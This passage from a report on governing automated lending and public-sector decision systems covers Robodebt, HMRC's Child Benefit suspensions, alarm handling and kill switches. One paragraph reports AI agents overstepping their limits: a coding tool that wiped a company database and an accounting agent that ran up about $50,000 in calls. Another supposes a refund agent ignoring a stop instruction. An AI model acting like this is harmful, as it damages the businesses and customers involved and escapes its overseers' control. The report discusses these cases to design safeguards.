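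Two inquiries disagree about how much of this was dishonest. The royal commission found it "not credible" that anyone closely involved in the 2015 proposal believed it no longer needed a change in the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) accepted that some officials honestly believed this, because staff had long used averaging by hand as a last resort. It found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading Social Services in 2015 and the other by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It referred neither for prosecution because there was not enough admissible evidence. It cleared four others, including Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet.

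Its description of how Cabinet worked will sound familiar to company directors. The proposal was one of 51 from the social services portfolio that year. Ministers on the spending committee met for four to six hours at a time over several weeks and relied on summaries, with "usually scant regard to the attachments". The summaries depended on the proposals behind them, and this proposal had left out averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that independent legal advice would very probably have stopped the scheme from going ahead without a change in the law.

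The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended attaching any legal advice about the need for new legislation to every version of a proposal sent to other agencies or ministers. It also recommended that agencies finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not. The lender's board could adopt both rules at almost no cost.

The royal commission also recommended that senior staff spend time serving the public directly. The lender's directors could each read ten randomly chosen refusals a month. They would see what a refused applicant receives, though they would be unlikely to discover a fault, since only about one June refusal in 68 came from the broken feed.

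Carney, a legal scholar who criticised Robodebt's use of averaging while the scheme was running, assesses the later reforms in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*. Carney considers them promising but untested, and thinks they do little about the deeper structural causes.

### One name for each system

The royal commission wanted "accountability for organisations and individuals" that develop or operate AI systems, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The OCC's framework likewise suggests that boards and senior managers may identify accountable executives and an owner for each use.

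The practical reason to name one person as responsible for a system is speed. When an alarm goes off at the lender, staff know who can order a stop, and the board knows whom to question. If a committee owns the system, each member can reasonably assume another is handling the problem. The American Banker article that called for naming one person per agent adds that agents pass their output to one another, so an error can spread far beyond the system where it began. Several owners may then be involved, and somebody has to answer for the whole process. The argument is plausible, but the article offers no evidence that naming a person makes failures rarer.

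There are good arguments against naming an owner. That person can become a scapegoat for decisions made higher up. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that an unrealistic timetable and pressure from a superior contributed to the misconduct of the official who misled Social Services. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* argues that findings against individuals won't be enough to fix the system. A named owner also has a reason to play down bad news. J. Moss, who answers for the lender's loan decisions, doesn't run the credit bureau or assign the analysts who read alarms.

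The lender should still name one person for each system, because having no single owner is worse when a fault is costing $500,000 a day. But the owner needs the authority to stop the system and enough money to run it safely. Risk managers should write the monthly page, so that owners don't report on themselves. If Moss asked for weekend cover in April and executives refused, the page should include that refusal. The lender should also judge owners partly on how soon they report a fault, because owners who lose a bonus whenever something breaks will be slow to report it.

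### What surveys of boards show

Many more boards discuss AI than specify what they want to know about it. The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) surveyed directors and others who serve the boards of US public companies in 2025. Its *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025) found that more than 62% of directors said their board set aside time for the full board to discuss AI. NACD's *Governance Surveys* lists what the boards had done, based on 146 responses. About 27% had written AI oversight into a committee's duties, 23% had checked where their company was using AI, and only 6%, or nine respondents, had set metrics for management's reports.

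Other surveys also found that boards are paying more attention to AI. *Governance of AI* (Marks, Abrash and Probst, 2025) reports a survey by the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte in which 31% of respondents said AI was not on the board's agenda, down from 45% in the previous survey. Two-thirds said their boards didn't know enough about AI. In a 2026 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti and BoardProspects, 26% of directors said they discussed AI at every meeting (Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting*).

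In PwC's *Board effectiveness* (2026), a survey of 523 executives carried out with The Conference Board, a business research group, only 41% rated their board's overall work excellent or good, though that was the highest share since at least 2021. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* surveyed members of a professional body for corporate governance staff in March and April 2026. The answers covered 92 public and 14 private companies, most of which had no policy on the board's own use of AI.

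Most of these sponsors sell advice or training to boards, so they benefit if directors feel unprepared. The respondents also describe their own organisations, and people interested in governance are probably more likely to answer.

None of these surveys measures whether better reports reduce wrong decisions or help organisations fix faults sooner. Robodebt and Michigan suggest that poor reporting lets harm continue, but people study those cases because they went badly. Organisations with equally poor reports but no scandal attract no inquiry, so nobody knows how common they are. Better information may not be enough, either. Australian ministers could read about Robodebt's wrong debts in the newspapers in January 2017, but the government kept averaging people's incomes for almost three more years.

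The lender can at least test whether its report helps directors notice a fault. It could give the poor June page to three people with board experience and the better one to three others, then ask each what went wrong that month and what they would do about it. Six people are too few to show much about boards in general, but if nobody who read the better page mentions the unread alarm, that page needs rewriting.

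## Responding to alarms and testing the monitoring

In the invented lender's June incident, an alarm went off on the first night, but it went to an analyst who was on leave, so the lender still wrongly refused about 9,000 people. An alarm helps only if it reaches someone who knows what to do and has permission to do it. The lender has to arrange this beforehand, because each hour spent discussing what to do while the credit bureau feed is broken leads to about 62 more wrong refusals.

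### Six steps, and who decides

| Step | Who decides | Deadline after the alarm | In the broken feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Duty analyst | 30 minutes | Sees blank histories for one bank's customers |
| Contain | Duty manager | 1 hour | Puts those customers' applications on hold |
| Diagnose | Head of engineering | Same day | Finds that the bureau renamed a data field |
| Repair | Business owner, after a risk manager checks the evidence | None; the hold stays until then | Approves a corrected feed |
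| Find and compensate | Compliance officer | List in 2 days, letters in 2 weeks | Rescores everyone refused since the field changed |
| Report | Risk manager | Executives the same day | States how many people and how much money |

The duty manager needs standing permission to pause lending. If getting permission takes eight hours and standing permission cuts that to one, the lender saves about $87,500 each time a feed like this breaks. Some pauses will prove unnecessary, and if executives criticise the manager for them, the next manager will wait until they are certain before pausing.

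Software should pass an alarm to the next person if nobody acknowledges it within ten minutes. If each of three people answers 80% of the time, all three will miss one alarm in 125. This assumes they miss alarms for unrelated reasons, so the three people on call shouldn't all attend the same conference.

Engineers should restart a system more slowly than they stop it. After the repair, they can rerun last week's applications and then let the system decide 5% of new ones, or 2,500 a day. Reviewers who read 400 of those decisions are about as likely to spot a remaining fault as they would be at full volume, but the system would wrongly refuse 75 people a day because of the fault instead of 1,500.

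The person who reports the incident should also record when staff first learned of it, because some legal deadlines run from that moment.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose a fault like the broken feed is present on one day in 100. The reviewers' daily sample of 400 files catches it on 85% of those days and raises a false alarm on 0.8% of normal days. Over 1,000 days, the lender can expect 8.5 real alarms and about eight false ones:

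*share of alarms that are real = (f × c) ÷ (f × c + (1 − f) × a)*

Here f is the share of days with a fault, c is the chance of catching it and a is the chance of a false alarm on a normal day. The chance that an alarm is real is 0.0085 ÷ (0.0085 + 0.0079), or about 52%. If only one day in 1,000 had a fault, the same alarm would be real about 10% of the time.

Most alarms can be real even when the monitoring misses most faults. If reviewers noticed only 60% of wrong decisions, false alarms would almost disappear and about 97% of alarms would be real, but the sample would trigger an alarm on only 15% of the days the fault was present.

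To confirm an alarm, the lender could read another 400 files. The chance of a real fault would rise to 99% if that sample also had at least 16 mistakes, and fall to 14% if it didn't. But reading the files takes 40 hours, and the analyst can usually learn as much in a few minutes by checking the causes reviewers recorded. The mistakes in a false alarm have a mixture of causes, while most of those during the broken feed involve a blank credit history.

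### When to pause before anyone is sure

While the analyst checks, the lender has to choose between continuing and pausing. Pausing makes sense when

*chance the fault is real × extra wrong decisions per hour × cost of each > decisions delayed per hour × cost of each delay*

The broken feed causes about 62 wrong refusals an hour at $200 each, which costs about $12,500. If there is an even chance that the feed is broken, pausing saves about $6,250 an hour on average. Each hour of pausing also delays about 2,080 decisions, so the pause is worthwhile if each delay costs less than $3.

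Whether it does depends mostly on how many applicants give up. The lender approves 60% of applications and earns $300 on each loan, so an application is worth $180 on average. Delaying an application therefore costs an average of $3 if one delayed applicant in 60 gives up. An hour's wait at three in the morning will probably lose hardly anyone, but on a Saturday afternoon an applicant sitting in a car showroom may take the dealer's loan instead.

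A narrower pause is easier to justify. If the analyst already suspects one bank's data, the lender can hold only that bank's customers, about 104 an hour, and the pause is worthwhile if each delay costs less than $60. The lender could also keep paying out approved loans and hold only the refusals, about 900 an hour. Each delay would then have to cost less than about $7, but a refusal that the lender hasn't sent yet is easy to correct. Holding only refusals would be the wrong choice if the system were mistakenly approving people who can't repay.

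The duty manager should redo this calculation every hour, because new evidence can change the estimated chance of a fault and each delay costs more the longer people wait. If a second sample lowers that chance to 14%, for example, pausing all decisions saves only $1,750 an hour, or 84 cents per delayed decision, and lending should probably resume.

These figures include only the lender's losses. If the extra interest that refused applicants pay elsewhere is added, each wrong refusal costs about $900, and the lender could accept delays costing up to about $13.50 each.

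### Ways to intervene

| Intervention | Time needed | Works well when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic limit | Seconds | Harm shows up as unusual amounts or counts | Each action looks normal |
| Slower operation | Minutes | Nobody knows yet whether there is a fault | A single error does serious harm |
| Older version | Minutes to an hour | An update caused the fault | The older version reads the same bad data |
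| Manual fallback | Hours | 4,000 or fewer applications a day are affected | Loan officers rely on the same bad data |
| Full stop | Minutes, if staff have practised | The harm is severe and the cause unknown | It lasts for days, at up to $9 million a day |

For the broken feed, the lender should hold applications from the affected bank's customers and send them to loan officers, who would need to get credit histories from another source. Returning to last month's model would not help, because the fault is in the feed. Knight Capital's staff made a fault worse by removing new code before they knew the cause.

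AI agents often act too fast for a person to step in. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that an AI coding tool wiped a company's database in nine seconds in April 2026. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes an accounting agent at a financial company that repeatedly tried to correct a corrupted record. It made more than 15,000 paid calls to other software in under an hour, at a cost of about $50,000, and disrupted customers' transactions. The details are second-hand, because Churchill writes for a vendor's blog and takes the case from a report by Google Cloud and Mandiant. At about $3.30 per call, a limit of 500 calls would have stopped the agent after it had spent about $1,700.

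A limit can cause a failure if nobody has planned what happens when the system reaches it. Converge Digest reports that a file the internet company Cloudflare used to manage bots doubled in size and exceeded a built-in limit, crashing the software that handles web traffic. Cloudflare restored most services by going back to an earlier version of the file. A safer design would have rejected the new file and kept using the old one.

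When staff tell the lender's refund agent to stop, the payment system should also refuse its login, so that refunds stop even if the agent doesn't follow the instruction. Staff then need a list of the agent's unfinished tasks, because when it restarts, it could resend a refund that it had sent but not yet recorded.

### What bank examiners ask about stopping a system

US bank examiners have started to ask about these arrangements. The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), a Reuters story from June, cites three people familiar with the examinations. They said the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking whether banks have "kill switches" to shut down AI systems, who has authority to intervene, and what the contingency plans are. One of them said examiners also ask how a bank would leave a supplier whose system had a safety breach. At that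 point the agencies were gathering information and had not required any particular arrangement.

*U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) describes the same reporting and adds that examiners want to see documented backup plans. By October, regulators were increasing efforts to contain AI risks, according to six people cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

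Many banks seem poorly prepared to shut down AI models or report their failures, though the best-known figure exaggerates this. *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026) covers a survey of 230 US bankers by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software. Shutdown arrangements were the area where 34% said they were least prepared, and 38% named failure reporting. The headline's 72% is the sum of the two. A bank can be least prepared in an area and still have something in place, so the survey doesn't show how many banks lack a kill switch.

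### The UK's Child Benefit suspensions

In 2025 the UK tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), suspended Child Benefit payments to 23,794 families because travel records suggested that they had left the country. HMRC later accepted that 59% of them were eligible. The main account is *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, the government's independent auditor. Data matching selected the families, and staff acted on the matches in bulk. The system was not fully automated, because HMRC told the auditor that staff made each decision to suspend.

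A 2024 pilot had gone fairly well. Staff checked payroll records before contacting anyone and dropped anyone who still had a UK job. Experienced staff weren't available for the full rollout, so HMRC used temporary staff and moved the payroll check to the end of the process because it was too complicated for them. The travel data also covered five years instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun.

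The travel data had known gaps. It could record a flight that somebody had booked but missed, and it didn't include people who flew out and came back by ferry or train. HMRC stopped each family's payments at once and asked for proof of residence afterwards. People who had travelled to most European countries received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

HMRC expected more phone calls as it opened more cases, so the number of calls alone meant little. The share of open cases that produced a call was a better signal:

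| Week starting | New cases | Calls | Calls as a share of open cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 15 | 1,438 | 132 | 4% |
| September 22 | 2,520 | 403 | 8% |
| September 29 | 3,607 | 1,131 | 13% |
| October 6 | 4,024 | 1,486 | 12% |
| October 13 | 4,599 | 2,156 | 13% |
| October 20 | 5,240 | 2,798 | 13% |
| October 27 | 743 | 3,205 | 16% |

HMRC realised around mid-October that it had to act, and stopped opening new cases at the end of the month. Its busiest week fell in between. If it had paused on October 6, it would have suspended about 14,000 fewer families, perhaps 8,000 of them eligible. The case for pausing then is easier to see in hindsight, because the share had also reached 10% for a week in August, when there were far fewer calls.

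Checking a small random sample of cases before the expansion would have been more reliable than waiting for calls. HMRC had opened about 2,000 cases by mid-September. The simpler payroll check it brought back in the autumn cleared 22% of all cases. If the early cases were similar, a sample of 200 would have contained about 44 people with a job in the UK.

HMRC's measures weren't designed to expose this problem. HMRC tracked how many claims broke the rules and how much money it saved, but it didn't directly measure how claimants fared. Total complaints didn't rise, but that total covered all of HMRC's Child Benefit checks. HMRC's internal auditors later found that no single senior person had been responsible for the rollout and that staff had removed the payroll check without a formal risk assessment.

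Once it acted, HMRC handled several things well: it restored 5,327 payments automatically by mid-November, let people confirm their eligibility by phone and apologised. It had finished 93% of the eligible families' cases by the end of December, but it couldn't tell the auditor how long families had waited on average. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about one in 280 of those it had cleared. People had to show financial loss or distress to get anything, so this figure is weak evidence of how much harm they suffered, though HMRC cited it as a sign that claimants' experience had not been so bad. The lender would do better to send a fixed payment to everyone on its list and invite larger claims from those who lost more.

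Through the suspensions, HMRC also found 38% of the families ineligible and estimated savings of £60 million. Some of the 59% may have been ineligible too, because confirming by phone required less proof. But HMRC could have found the ineligible families without stopping everyone's payments first. When it restarted in March 2026, it opened only 50 cases a week, checked the handling of every one, and gave families a month to reply before suspending payments. HMRC has since told a parliamentary committee that this cautious phase ended successfully and that the work has moved to "a controlled business-as-usual process".

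### Alert fatigue

People who receive too many false alarms stop taking alarms seriously, a problem called alert fatigue. The lender's 200 daily statistical tests would produce about 730 false alarms a year at the 1% significance level. If a fault is present on three or four days a year and the tests catch it every time, only about one alarm in 200 is real.

Suppose staff open only a quarter of their alerts. Tests that flag every fault would then lead to action on only a quarter of the faults. A stricter set of tests that flags 70% of faults would work better if it produced few enough alerts for staff to read them all. A detector's sensitivity is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness unless somebody also measures what people do with its alerts.

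Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources, 15 of which described poor alerts or badly set thresholds, which can make engineers less responsive. Statistical tests and self-adjusting thresholds partly solve this, but repeated alerts, false alerts and multiple alerts for one fault remain unsolved problems. With Epic's original sepsis model, clinicians would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. These figures don't measure how many real alarms tired staff ignore. The lender could measure that by recording when someone opens each alert and what they do next.

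Software can also reduce the number of alarms people have to read. The broken feed might set off separate alarms for blank fields, falling approvals, reviewers' findings and complaints. If all four involve the same bank, the software should combine them into one message showing what changed, when it started, how many people it affects each hour and what the reader is allowed to stop.

Deleting an alarm because it is usually false is risky. If an alarm has been false 20 times in a row, up to about 14% of its future alerts could still be real. A half-hour check costs perhaps $25, while the broken feed costs $12,500 an hour, so an alarm that is real even one time in 50 is worth checking. But it shouldn't wake anyone at night if the check can wait until morning.

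### How much evidence there is that monitoring works

Organisations that buy monitoring tools get little proof that the tools catch faults. Of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, 78 presented an approach or a tool:

| Evidence offered | Sources |
|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 45 |
| Offline or controlled evaluation | 24 |
| Evaluation in live production | 9 |

Of the 45 without a formal evaluation, 42 came from outside academic publishing, mostly from suppliers' websites. One supplier reports that its customers resolve incidents 20% to 30% faster, but Naveed and colleagues class this as an unevaluated claim. Most of the offline tests used stored data to check whether a detector finds known failures. These tests can't show whether anyone would have read the alert or known how to respond.

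The evaluations that do exist mostly measure technical performance, such as detection accuracy and the delay that monitoring adds. Few measure effects on the people who use the monitoring or on the organisation's results. The review also found much more work on detecting problems than on explaining or correcting them. The most common difficulty, reported by 31 sources, was finding which part of a system had caused a fault. Unclear responsibilities and missing skills came next, with 30 sources.

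Monitoring may still work. Companies may test theirs thoroughly and keep the results private, and a review of published sources would miss those results. Rao and colleagues also describe validated methods for monitoring AI after release as being at an early stage, and report that practitioners repeatedly asked for more guidance. A lender can't yet look up how well its monitoring should perform, so it has to find out for itself.

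Before buying a new detector, the lender could run it silently beside the old one for three months and compare which faults each finds. But if faults are present on one day in 100, three months will include only about one such day, so the trial would also need artificial faults.

### Testing the lender's monitoring

The lender can inject faults into a copy of its loan system that makes no real decisions, while sending the resulting alarms to the people who would normally receive them. Four such tests might produce these results:

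| Injected fault | Extra wrong decisions per hour | Fault to alarm | Alarm to pause | Total wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank histories, large bank | 62 | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 78 |
| Monthly salaries read as annual | 188 | 1 hour | 3 hours | 750 |
| Blank histories, small bank | 2.5 | 6 days | 2 hours | 365 |
| Model approves people with a 10% chance of default | 62 | None in 30 days | – | 45,000 |

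The salary error affected more people than the lender's limit of 500 even though the alarm came quickly, because staff took three hours to pause the model. Giving staff permission in advance to pause it might help, whereas a better detector would make little difference. The small bank's fault took six days to find but still stayed within the limit. No alarm caught the bad approvals, because they would only show up once borrowers missed payments. The lender therefore needs another control, such as a daily cap on loans to any group that the model has suddenly started to approve.

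A few tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If the monitoring catches 17 of 20 injected faults, its true catch rate could plausibly be from 62% to 97%. Staff also tend to inject faults they already know how to detect. The lender should include every fault that has caused a past incident, and ask somebody outside the monitoring team to choose the rest.

Drills test whether staff respond promptly and whether the switch that pauses lending works. The lender could trigger a test alarm on a Saturday night and time how long the duty manager takes to answer and reach the right screen. Occasionally, it should actually pause lending for ten minutes. At average volume, this delays about 350 applications and costs about $1,000, at $3 each, or less at a quiet hour. That is a small expense for checking that the switch works and the manager's password hasn't expired. The lender could also send its loan officers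 4,000 applications in one day to see whether they can decide 80 each.

A coverage check looks for faults that no alarm would catch. The inventory already describes plausible failures for each system. Suppose ten Tier 1 systems have five each. Staff might find that 30 of the 50 failures have an alarm tested in the past year, 12 have an untested alarm, and eight have no alarm. Staff should address those eight first. The check should also include failures of the monitoring itself. A chart that stops receiving data may show no errors, so the lender also needs an alarm for missing data.

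For real incidents, the lender should measure the time to detection from the first wrong decision, which it can find in the decision records. Measuring from the first alarm would make any monitoring look fast, because it leaves out the delay before the alarm. Even when measured correctly, the average detection time makes the monitoring look better than it is, because it excludes faults that nobody has found. The lender should therefore also record who noticed each fault first. If customers or journalists found six of the last ten faults, the alarms are missing too many, even if they caught the other four quickly.

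### Independent audits

Somebody other than the people who built the monitoring should also test it, because the builders have reasons to believe in it. Kim and colleagues distinguish an audit, which examines a system's results after release, from assurance, which also examines how people built and ran it. The lender needs both, since an audit might find that an alarm failed in June, while assurance would use interviews and rotas to find out why the alarm went to somebody on leave. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not establish that a better process causes better results.

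Aerospace has a stricter tradition, which *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) compares with AI. Aerospace audits of how parts work together require independent outside auditors, a traceable process that follows a standard, and tests at the same level as the possible fault, so a fault that arises between parts requires a test of the whole system. The paper's search for AI audits that went beyond the model in this way found 58 documents. About two-thirds proposed or discussed an approach instead of applying an existing one, and only 5% concerned finance. The search ended in November 2024, so newer work may have improved on this.

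For the lender, testing at the right level means following one fault from start to finish. An auditor could choose a fault without telling the monitoring team, inject it into the copy of the loan system, and check whether the alarm goes off, who responds, and whether that person puts the right applications on hold. The auditor could then ask the compliance team to list everyone the fault would have harmed, and compare that list with the actual list of altered applications. If the auditor altered 300 applications and the team finds 240, one in five of the affected applicants would have received no letter.
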